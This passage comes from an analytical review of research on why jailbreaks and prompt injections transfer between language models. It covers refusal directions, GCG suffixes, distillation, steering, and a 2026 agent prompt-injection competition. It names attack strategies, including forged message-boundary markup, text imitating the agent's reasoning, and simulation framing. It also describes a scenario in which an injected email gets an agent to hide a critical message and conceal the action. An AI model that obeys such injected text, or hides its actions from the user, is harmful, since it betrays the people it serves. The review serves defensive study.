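In the most demanding test, Guo and colleagues paid 127 remote workers to attack the models, with bonuses for success and the chance to revise their attacks. The workers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained model. Retraining also made the model somewhat worse at answering ordinary questions. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%.

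This is the best evidence on any of the candidate causes, because Guo and colleagues changed the training and kept the underlying model the same. However, OpenAI ran the tests on its own model, partly with private data, and showing that training can make a large difference doesn't prove that it caused the difference between, say, Llama and Gemma. Still, training could explain gaps of 10 or 20 points without any difference in network structure.

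Training also changed how well other defences worked, including changes to the message format. Repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its ability. In the retrained model, such additions generally reduced ability more and improved robustness less, and some made it less robust.

Other teams have trained models on conflicting instructions in different ways. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) rewrites existing instruction-following tasks so that some user requests contradict the system message, and trains reasoning models to consider how the request and the system message relate before answering. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) concludes from this research that models rarely follow the instruction hierarchy reliably without additional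 training.

### Changes to the network

In an ordinary network, each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and not on who wrote it. The word "translate" has the same vector in a system message as in a malicious email. Only the markers and the order of the text indicate the source. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu et al.) argues that this signal is likely to fade in long inputs, since only a few tokens carry it, and that attackers can forge the markers.

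They therefore add the source to every token. If xₘ is the token at position m and hₘ is its source (system, user, data or the model's own output), the network receives

eₘ = E_tok[xₘ] + E_seg[hₘ]

where E_tok contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary and E_seg one for each of the four sources. The network learns the source vectors during fine-tuning. This requires very few new parameters, only 16,384 for a network whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each. A forged marker doesn't help an attacker much here, because the software assigns the source and the text of the message can't change it.

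Wu and colleagues compared models fine-tuned with and without these source vectors. The vectors raised average robustness by up to 15.75% on one benchmark and 18.68% on another. These were the best results among several set-ups, so the typical gain was smaller. The vectors have no meaning until training gives them one, so even this change to the input needs suitable training examples to work. Wang and colleagues point out that the tests, as usual, put attacks only in the lower-ranked text, and that their own tests could show whether models really learn roles from the vectors.

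Ordinary networks all lack source vectors, so this flaw can't explain the differences between families. Differences in structure could still contribute. The two Gemma 4 models in McCauley and colleagues' table come fairly close to a test of this. The 31B model uses all its parameters for every token, while 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network and uses about four billion parameters at a time. The 31B model did better by 14 points with reasoning off and by 7 with it on. But the two also differ in size, almost eightfold counting only the parameters in use, and perhaps in training. McCauley and colleagues set out to compare finished models, not designs, and their figures can't show how much of the gap comes from the mixture-of-experts structure.

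### Inside Llama-3.1-8B

Balp-Straffon and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system message least often, for an internal signal of how it will settle the conflict. A model that rarely follows the system message might have no such signal. At each layer, a network represents the text so far as a list of numbers, its activations. The researchers used a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, and chose the weights so that the sum is high when the model is about to follow the system message and low when it is about to follow the user.

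The best probe predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on the two outcomes, so guessing gives 0.5.) Much of this accuracy is possible without looking inside the model, because some conflicts nearly always go the same way. A classifier that received only the type of conflict, the wording styles and which constraint was in the system message reached 0.80, so the activations added 17 percentage points.

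Balp-Straffon and colleagues found similar signals in Qwen2.5-7B (0.95, against 0.75 from surface features) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93, against 0.77). These results are weaker because the best probes read the activations after the model had begun to reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probes used the last token of the reply, when the text already showed which instruction the model had followed. Probes trained on one category of conflict also did little better than chance on other categories, averaging 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. If the models had one general signal for whose instruction they follow, the probes should have worked across categories.

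A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. To test for that, the researchers changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it wrote its reply:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer, v is a direction and α is the steering strength. They tried this on four conflicts, including JSON against plain text and past against present tense. The best direction was the average of four probes, one for each conflict. It raised the rate at which the model followed the system message from 0.132 to 0.530, counting only replies that were not broken by repetition or similar faults. For two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction, the rate hardly changed. Some apparent successes were spurious. In one example, the steered reply used the future tense instead of the past, and the checking program counted it as the present.

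The direction that separated the two outcomes best on these conflicts raised the rate only to 0.156. The formula for it suggests why:

θ = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

In this formula, μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations before replies that follow the system and the user, respectively, and Σ describes how the activations vary within each group. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to numbers that vary little. Suppose one number differs by 1 between the groups and typically varies by 1 within them, while another differs by only 0.1 but varies by 0.01. If the two vary independently, the first gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 1,000. The second predicts the outcome very well, but most of the difference between the groups lies in the first, which a push along θ would barely change. The second number may also have no influence on the reply. The conflicts with the largest differences dominated a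 probe trained on all four together, so it steered the others poorly.

With steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message far more often without retraining or new components, so its usual failure to do so is not a fixed limit of its architecture, at least for these conflicts. The experiment covered only one model and four formatting conflicts, so it doesn't show that other model families resolve conflicts in the same way, or that the same steering would protect a password. The signal also doesn't show that the model represents which instruction should win, because any model that sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other must somehow encode which one it is about to follow.

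An earlier paper, *Who is in charge?* (Zeng, 2025), also probed how models represent conflicts, but derived its steering directions from social cues. According to Balp-Straffon and colleagues, those directions did not reliably reverse the outcome. The two results are compatible, because a direction can capture something about authority without much affecting which instruction the model follows.

### How far "architecture-specific" is justified

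There is little evidence that the differences come from architecture in the strict sense. Retraining changed how GPT-5-Mini handled conflicting instructions, a reasoning setting changed the results for Gemma 4, and steering the activations changed those for Llama-3.1-8B. None of these interventions altered the model's architecture. The structural flaw with the best evidence is shared by ordinary networks, so it is unlikely to explain why they differ.

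Architecture may still contribute to the differences. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train models with different architectures on the same data, with the same tokenizer and template. For example, they could train an ordinary transformer, which compares tokens with one another, and a state-space model, which keeps a running summary of the text.

If "architecture" only means the model family, "architecture-specific" is less wrong but still too broad, because models within a family differ so much. "Model-specific" is more accurate, though sometimes also too broad. GPT-5-Mini and its retrained version have the same architecture and developer, yet people successfully attacked the original on three times as many tasks. An attack that works on only one of them is specific to a round of training.

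## What predicts whether a prompt will work on another model

Because architecture explains little about transfer, researchers have looked for better predictors in models' activations. Some compare how two models represent the same text, since a prompt that works on one should also work on the other if both process it similarly. Others study how adversarial prompts change a single model's activations, to find out what distinguishes the prompts that work on many models.

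### Similarity between two models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They revised the paper in 2026 as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They applied each of 33 jailbreak strategies from a public collection, including role play, persuasion, ciphers and ready-made suffixes, to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. Every model answered each prompt ten times, for a total of about two million replies. GPT-4o mini scored the replies from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

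The ten scores for a prompt, s₁ to s₁₀, give two measures:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

Angell and colleagues measured a prompt's strength on the source model and its success on the target. Strength is the average score of ten replies, so it reflects how reliably the prompt works. Success is the score of the worst reply, and they counted the target as broken if it reached 0.5. If a model refuses nine times and then gives a reply that scores 0.9, the prompt's strength is only 0.09 but its success is 0.9. The two measures can differ a lot because, for roughly a quarter of the prompts, the highest and lowest of the ten scores were at least 0.75 apart.

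To measure how alike two models are, they gave both of them 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the network. They chose this depth because it predicted transfer best. The activations of two models are hard to compare directly, since one model may use 4,096 numbers where another uses 3,584. So for each instruction they found the 100 others whose activations were nearest in the same model, and drew a link, or edge, to each of these neighbours. This produces one graph per model, and the similarity of two models is

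similarity = (edges in both graphs) / (edges in at least one graph)

If there are six instructions and each has one neighbour, each model's graph has six edges. If the models agree on the neighbour for four instructions and disagree on the other two, the graphs share four edges and have 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 distinct edges in total, so their similarity is 4/8 = 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 therefore means that the models agree on two-thirds of the neighbours, not half. In the real experiment, models that picked neighbours at random would score about 0.005.

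Rotating all of a model's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect this measure. That is appropriate for text prompts because, by Gupta and colleagues' algebra, such a rotation doesn't affect whether they transfer. But when Gupta's team attacked language models' activations directly, the attacks worked on the intended model and failed on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes that such attacks transfer only when the models' internal geometries correlate. Two models could have the same neighbours by Angell's measure and still fail that stricter condition.

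### A one-sided result

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on the source predicted whether it would break the target. They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't. AUROC is 1 if every prompt that broke the target was stronger on the source than every prompt that didn't, and 0.5 if strength on the source predicts no better than chance. This is close to the prompt-by-prompt comparison needed to tell shared weaknesses from separate ones, because two models with unrelated weaknesses would score about 0.5 even if both were easy to break.

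No pair of highly similar models had a low score. Scores for dissimilar pairs varied, and some were as high as those for similar pairs. A strong jailbreak on one model will therefore probably work on a very similar model, but one can't conclude much about whether it will work on a dissimilar one. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation as loose.

The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, and the team concluded that it grows stronger with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are versions of Llama 70B, so the trend comes from 15 different pairs. Across all 20 models, too, those from the same family tended to be more similar than those from different families. Models in a family often also share training data and a tokenizer, either of which could help prompts transfer. Angell acknowledged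 that similarity might be a proxy for the actual cause of transfer.

A high score also doesn't mean that most prompts transfer. If only 1% of prompts broke the target, but these were the strongest 1% on the source, the score would be perfect. The same prompts can also work on two models that don't resemble each other in any special way. Some of the 33 strategies may be better than others against nearly every model, and some of the 313 requests may be mild enough that most models will answer them. This could be why some dissimilar pairs scored well.

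The rule that similar models share weaknesses may have an exception. During Angell's talk, an audience member pointed out that a model before refusal training and the same model after it would represent harmless text almost identically but refuse very different things. Angell accepted that one could construct such a case. The 20 models include no such pair, because all of them had gone through safety training. GPT-5-Mini and its retrained version might come close, because people broke the original three times as often, but nobody has published a measurement of how similar the two are.

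Models fine-tuned from the same original model are a more common case of close similarity. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict whether a jailbreak would transfer to models fine-tuned from it. The predictions were about 75% accurate for a fine-tuned model that was not used to build the predictor.

In their revised paper, Angell and colleagues add that persona-style jailbreaks, which work through ordinary language, transferred far more often than ciphers. They suggest that persona-style jailbreaks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of each model. A simpler explanation for at least some of the cipher failures is that the target couldn't read the prompt, in which case the failure isn't evidence of resistance. In the talk, Angell gave an example of a scrambled request that a model misunderstood and answered harmlessly.

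Readability evidently helps a prompt transfer but doesn't guarantee it. According to Angell, a long role-play prompt called AIM worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models and poorly on the rest.

### Making two models more alike

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues tried to make models more similar through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's replies. The student served as the source and the teacher as the target. Each student learned from a teacher in a different model family: Qwen 2.5 7B from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B from Gemma 2 27B.

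Each student model was trained on its teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. Such fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse, so the team mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student itself had generated. The training data included none of the teachers' responses to harmful requests.

Similarity between Gemma 2 27B and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the share of neighbours they agreed on rose from about 44% to 59%. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These gains are large, given that Angell and colleagues had rarely found a similarity above 0.5 between any two models. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation within the Llama family had almost no effect, which Angell and colleagues attributed partly to how much these models already have in common.

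Transfer improved as well. The team averaged the success on the teacher of prompts whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold. This average rose in all three pairs at every threshold they used, between 0.5 and 0.9. Angell described the improvement as a little marginal for the standard prompts, though greater for the larger models. The team also used GCG to build new suffixes on the students before and after distillation. The relative gain in transfer for these suffixes was marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% for the next and higher for the largest. This test used the best checkpoint from each distillation run, which may have inflated the gain.

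Angell's results suggest that a model trained on another model's conversations can become a useful stand-in for that model when developing adversarial prompts, even if it has copied only harmless answers. This helps explain why the suffixes that Zou and colleagues built partly on Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, worked best on GPT-3.5.

### Whether the experiment shows cause

Angell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the added similarity "causally improves the transferability of jailbreaks". The published abstract of the 2026 version uses "systematically" instead, a weaker word that is easier to defend.

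In the test with standard prompts, the prompts and the teacher stayed the same, so the teacher was just as vulnerable to each prompt after the distillation as before. The distillation changed which prompts counted as strong on the student. Suppose that ten prompts break the student at first and four of them also break the teacher, for a transfer rate of 40%. If the distilled student learns to resist three of the six that fail on the teacher, seven prompts still break it, and four of those break the teacher. The transfer rate is now 57%, although no prompt has become more effective.

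Something like this happened with AIM. Its average strength against Qwen 2.5 7B was almost 0.9 before distillation and fell far as Qwen learned from Llama 3.1 8B, which usually resisted AIM. As Angell pointed out, Qwen picked up some of Llama's resistance from harmless replies alone. Qwen became a better predictor of which prompts would work on Llama partly because it became safer, at least against this prompt.

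The suffixes that the team built on the distilled students are better evidence, because these prompts were new. But training on a teacher's replies can change a student's style, abilities and refusals as well as its similarity score, and any of these changes might have made the suffixes more transferable. Transfer also did not track similarity exactly during training. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer.

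A useful control would be to distill the student from an unrelated third model and check whether suffixes built on the student still transfer better to the original target. If they did, similarity to the target could not be the reason. A listener at the talk asked whether any further fine-tuning might have made the student more robust, whatever its teacher. Angell said he wasn't sure the team had enough evidence to tell. The experiment does show that training a student on a target's harmless answers improved transfer to that target in three pairs of models, each trained with a single set of settings. It doesn't establish that similarity was the cause, but the result still matters to a company whose model's answers are available to anyone.

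### The refusal direction

A similarity score doesn't measure what a jailbreak does inside a model. Ball and colleagues studied this with the 10,000 GCG suffixes they had built on each of four models, Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. Most of their analysis is about universality, which is whether a suffix built for one request also works on the other 99 in the set when used on the same model. This gives 990,000 combinations of suffix and request per model.

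Their measures depend on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had described in 2024. To find it, researchers average a model's activations over a set of harmful requests, average them again over harmless ones, and subtract:

v = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. If a stands for the activations for a request alone, and a′ for the same request with a suffix, then Ball and colleagues define:

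refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

orthogonal shift = ‖(a′ − p(a′)) − (a − p(a))‖

Here p(a) is the part of a that lies along v. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request activates refusal without the suffix, and suffix push measures how much the suffix reduces this. Orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activations perpendicular to the refusal direction. For example, if a model has only two activations and a refusal direction of (1, 0), and adding a suffix to a request changes the activations from (5, 1) to (2, 5), the connectivity is 5, the push is 5 − 2 = 3 and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 1 = 4.

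The team used logistic regression to estimate how each measure relates to the chance of success when the others are held at their averages. In the table, a positive coefficient means that success becomes more likely as the measure increases. The last column gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the measures account for.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift | Variation explained |
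|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 | 69% |
| Vicuna 13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 | 19% |

Each coefficient is the change in the logarithm of the odds of success when a measure rises by one standard deviation. For Qwen, raising push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by about 21, which would turn a 5% chance of success into 53%. For Llama 3.2, it multiplies the odds by about 2.9, which would turn a 5% chance into 13%.

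Push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where connectivity mattered more. Orthogonal shift helped in two models and slightly hindered in the others. When Ball and colleagues tested each measure separately, connectivity made a significant difference only in Vicuna. Its effect in Qwen and Llama 2 appeared only in the joint analysis, possibly because of how the measures are defined. The refusal signal that remains after the suffix is the connectivity minus the push, so if two requests receive the same push, the one that started with higher connectivity has more of the signal left. The joint results may largely mean that a model refuses if much of its refusal signal remains.

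Push is a weaker discovery than it appears from its coefficients, because researchers already knew that removing the refusal direction stops a model from refusing. One would therefore expect successful suffixes to reduce activation along that direction. Researchers can also calculate push only by running the suffix on the model and reading its activations, which outsiders can't do with a commercial product. This makes the measure more useful for explaining why a suffix worked than for predicting whether it will work on an untested target.

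### Similar requests and different models

Ball and colleagues found that a suffix carries over only slightly better between requests with similar meanings. Similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in how well suffixes carried over when it was measured from the model's own activations, and at most 0.6% when it was measured with a separate program for comparing sentences. The effects were statistically significant in all four models, but with 990,000 observations even a very small effect can be significant. So a suffix built for a request about fraud may work about as well on an unrelated request as on another one about fraud.

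They applied the same regression to transfer between models, using 9,900 combinations in each direction. For suffixes transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the pattern resembled the one within Qwen, with coefficients of 1.34 for push and −1.26 for connectivity. They found no significant effects from Qwen to Llama 3.2, probably because so few suffixes worked in that direction. The evidence that push matters for transfer between models therefore comes from one pair of models, in one direction.

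Ball and colleagues also tried to confirm their results by intervening. When they reworded requests, attacks succeeded less often on those with a stronger link to the refusal direction, as predicted, but the correlations were only −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2. They then altered the search to favour suffixes with a larger push. The share of suffix-request combinations that succeeded on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. A similar change that favoured orthogonal shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7% in a much smaller test. In both cases, some settings produced worse suffixes than the ordinary search.

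These improvements are sizeable in relative terms, and they support the idea that the measures capture something real. But the final success rates were still under 3%, and the altered search was tested across different requests on one small model, not across models.

Suffixes are only one kind of jailbreak. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a mechanism shared by different kinds. They extracted a direction from the activations for one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken jailbreaks of quite different classes. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* also reports that effective jailbreaks noticeably reduce a model's perception of how harmful a prompt is. Different kinds of jailbreak may therefore have a similar effect inside a model. Angell is more doubtful that one mechanism explains them all. He accepts that suffixes suppress the refusal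 direction, but suspects that persona-style prompts work differently, by creating a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Intent and attention

Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, attribute failed transfer to how a model perceives the intent of a request. On their account, an adversarial suffix draws the source model's focus away from the words that reveal a harmful purpose, but a different model may still focus on those words and refuse. They say this happens because the search for a suffix fits it too closely to the source model's parameters.

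Attention is the mechanism by which a network passes information between tokens. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) traces the effect of GCG suffixes to the information that attention carries from the suffix to the last tokens of the chat template, just before the reply begins. Suffixes that dominate this flow more strongly tend to work on more requests. Like most of the analysis by Ball and colleagues, this finding concerns universality across requests, and a suffix that dominates attention in one model might not do so in another.

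### How the explanations fit together

These explanations mostly describe different stages of the same process. A suffix could supply most of the information that reaches the end of the prompt, leaving the harmful words with less influence there. The model would then represent the request as less harmful, its activations would move away from the refusal direction, and it would answer. The same could happen in a second model that represents the text in much the same way. No study has yet followed a set of prompts through all of these steps in several models, so this combination of the findings is plausible but not established.

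Angell's and Lin's teams disagree about why a prompt fails on another model. Angell and colleagues think the main obstacle is dissimilarity between the two models, while Lin's team thinks it is that the search has overfitted to the source model. Testing a heavily optimized suffix on a very similar model would help to decide between these explanations, and some existing evidence of this sort favours overfitting. The suffixes of Gubri and colleagues worked on the 7B version of Llama 2 but not on the 13B version, and the images of Schaeffer and colleagues lost much of their effect even between models that had started from the same weights. Neither Gubri's nor Schaeffer's team measured similarity in Angell's way, and images may behave differently from text. But both results suggest that similarity isn't enough when a search has fitted the attack to fine details of one model. Angell's main comparison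 was unlikely to reveal this, because only two of its 33 strategies used optimized suffixes, both ready-made.

Angell's work gives the strongest support to the view that models share their weaknesses. Angell and colleagues predicted that prompts would transfer better between models with more in common, particularly if one had learned from the other's outputs, and this happened in all three distillations. They also attribute transfer to shared representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". Their evidence doesn't support such a sharp contrast, because safety training helps determine which prompts a model refuses, and AIM worked on only a handful of models that had all been through such training.

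The rival view better fits the results for dissimilar models, since nothing in Angell's study predicts which of those pairs will share a weakness. Ball's regressions are also consistent with it. The refusal direction mattered in all four models, but push explained much less in Llama 3.2 than in Qwen, and a shift that helped against one model could hinder against another. Models may refuse by the same mechanism but differ in which token strings switch it off.

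## Which way prompts transfer between strong and weak models, and how the rates are measured

Researchers calculate transfer rates in different ways, so a single experiment can give several rates. Suppose someone tries the same 100 prompts on a source model and a target model. Twenty work on the source, and ten of those also work on the target. The transfer rate is 50% if it is calculated over the prompts that worked on the source, but 10% if it is calculated over all the prompts.

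The transfer rate also depends on the direction. If 40 of the 100 prompts work on the target, the rate from the target back to the source is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The same ten prompts work on both models, so this rate is lower than the 50% from source to target only because more prompts work on the target. The 50% is also less impressive than it looks, because 30 of the 80 prompts that failed on the source, or 38%, worked on the target.

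Papers don't always make clear which transfer rate they mean. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the share of all prompts that work on both models, but its appendix describes the same measure as the share of prompts successful on one model that also work on the other.

### Judges, repeated tries and missing baselines

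Success rates also depend on how researchers identify a success. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *CCJA*, scored five attack methods on seven open models twice, first by checking the replies for stock refusal phrases and then by using Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize unsafe text. The measured success rate was lower with Llama Guard in every case, by 4 to 25 percentage points. On one Mistral model, the choice of measure changed which of two attacks scored higher. GCG scored 93% and the other method 89% under the phrase check, but under Llama Guard GCG scored 76% and the other method 79%.

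If researchers count a prompt as successful when any reply is harmful, the success rate depends on how many replies they collect. A prompt that gets a harmful reply 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one harmful reply in ten tries. If researchers average the replies instead, the expected rate stays at 10% however many they collect. Cai and colleagues averaged, and their transfer rates rose little or not at all when they went from one reply per prompt to 35.

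Researchers usually test transfer with prompts that have worked once on the source model, but some of those worked by chance and would fail on a second try. The right baseline for a transfer rate is therefore the rate at which the same prompts work again on the source model, not 100%.

Many studies of transfer don't report how often the target model answers the same requests without an attack. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of many jailbreak methods, includes this baseline.

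### The 2026 prompt-injection competition

The most extensive evidence on the direction of transfer comes from a three-week competition on indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan AI, which had also run the 2025 agent competition, organized it with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

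The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent read, such as an email or a code comment. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply.

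Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to attack, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest, with 8.5%. The rates are much higher when counted by scenario, since participants successfully attacked Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini in all 37. Participants chose which attempts to submit for judging, and overall, 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions succeeded.

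None of these figures estimates how often attacks succeed in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and most of the models ran with reasoning turned off.

A model that resists attacks isn't necessarily more capable. Attack success had a weak negative correlation (−0.31) with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and it was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini as on Kimi.

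Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these on all 13 models and two additions, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. For models that can't read images, they left out the scenarios that needed them. The table shows how often attacks from several sources succeeded.

| Model the attacks had worked on | Number of attacks | On other models | On Claude Opus 4.5 |
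|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | at least 50% (rerun) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | up to 69% | over 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | over 10% on each | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

Attacks that had worked on robust models usually worked on vulnerable ones too, but few transferred in the other direction. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness in instruction following to overcome strong safety training, while simpler tricks are enough for vulnerable models.

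### How far selection explains the asymmetry

The competition's results don't show which model an attacker should start with, because Dziemian and colleagues treat a model as the source of an attack if the attack succeeded on it, even if the participant had developed the attack on another model. They warn that participants could adapt a successful strategy from one model to another, which may have inflated the transfer rates.

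Such copying could produce the asymmetry. If participants wrote their attacks on an easy model and then tried the best ones on Opus, the few that succeeded would count as Opus attacks. They would also work on the easy model because they had been developed against it.

Copying probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, so nobody could adapt attacks to it, yet attacks from Opus succeeded on it at least 44% of the time, compared with 16% for the full set of attacks.

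The choice of scenarios may explain some of that gap. The 44 Opus attacks come only from scenarios in which someone broke Opus, and every model may have been easy to break in those scenarios. Attacks from Qwen3 VL cover more scenarios, including some in which nobody broke Opus. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would show how much the scenarios matter.

The set also contains many more attacks from models that are easy to attack than from hard ones, with 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Opus. This distorts the averages for each target but not the comparison between sources, because each source has its own percentage. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of reruns on Opus, or about 67 times. At least 22 of those were reruns of its own 44 attacks, so fewer than 2% of the attacks from other models worked on it.

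Successful attacks often failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. At least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked again, about the same as for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL. The successes on Opus were therefore not mostly luck, although participants had needed about 200 attempts for each one. But because reruns often failed, some of these attacks may have worked more reliably on other models than on Opus.

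### Shared templates and differences between families

Some attacks needed only small wording changes to work in several scenarios. To find them, Dziemian and colleagues linked successful attacks whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, then kept the five clusters that covered at least three scenarios. The largest cluster contained 63 attacks that presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own control panel, and covered 21 scenarios and nine models.

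Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to weaknesses that major models share, perhaps because of similar training in instruction following. But the five clusters contain only 117 attacks, less than 5% of the successful ones in the analysis. In four of them, a single participant wrote every attack, so the size of these clusters partly reflects how often one person reused a template. As in the 2025 competition, a cluster that covers nine models may contain no single text that worked on all nine.

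The researchers also used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was writing text that looks like the agent's own reasoning, which ranked among the top three for OpenAI's models, Claude and the open-weight models. Markup that imitates the boundaries between messages worked better against GPT and Claude, while the open-weight models were more vulnerable to strategies that ranked lower overall.

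Dziemian and colleagues say this might mean that model families have "very unique weak points", but the evidence is weak. Most strategies succeeded at similar rates, between 3% and 4.3% of attempts, and participants used them unevenly across models and scenarios. When the team reran the attacks, imitated reasoning also succeeded slightly less often than some other strategies (27% compared with about 30%), possibly because reasoning formats differ between models. There is better evidence that some weaknesses are not shared: 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL, about a third of the attacks from Qwen in the set, worked on none of the closed models.

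### The same injections on six web agents

Shared weaknesses are easier to separate from selection when every model faces the same attacks. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted injections in copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The injections were meant to persuade agents doing ordinary tasks on these sites to click a button or link to a malicious page, and a click counted as a successful attack. Korgul and colleagues tested six models on all 630 combinations of 18 tasks and 35 injection templates.

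Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop injections on the most robust model and expect them to transfer to weaker ones.

However, the injections weren't developed on any particular model, and the asymmetry comes from dividing the same number of shared successes by different totals. Injections succeeded 80 times on GPT-5 and 273 times on DeepSeek-R1, and 71 of them worked on both. That is 89% of the successes on GPT-5 but 26% of those on DeepSeek-R1. If the two models had unrelated weaknesses, the expected rates would be 43% and 13%, which differ by the same ratio.

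The size of the overlap is more informative than the asymmetry. If models share weaknesses, injections that worked on GPT-5 should work on other models more often than those that failed on it. The table compares these two success rates, using counts calculated from the study's percentages.

| Target | Successes out of 630 | Of the 80 that worked on GPT-5 | Of the 550 that failed on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
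| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 (74%) | 45 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 (90%) | 56 (10%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 65 (81%) | 106 (19%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 (79%) | 129 (23%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 (89%) | 202 (37%) |

The difference is large for every target, which is strong evidence that the models share weaknesses. But part of the overlap arises because buttons worked much better than links on all the models. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5, so the table partly compares buttons with links.

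By a rough calculation, about 35 injections would work on both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated. Korgul and colleagues alternated buttons and links between tasks, so about half of the injections should be buttons. Allowing for the difference between buttons and links raises the expected overlap to about 47. The actual overlap was 71, so this difference explains about a third of the excess over 35. Some tasks may have been riskier than others for every agent, which would raise the overlap too.

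Llama 4 Maverick shows that a model can look like a good source of attacks without being well defended. It completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, the lowest share of the six models. Injections that had worked on it transferred 70% of the time on average, slightly more than those from Claude Sonnet 3.7. Llama may have clicked rarely because it often failed to get far enough in a task, and a model on which few injections succeed tends to have a high outgoing transfer rate, whatever the reason the others fail.

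### Mixed results for jailbreaks

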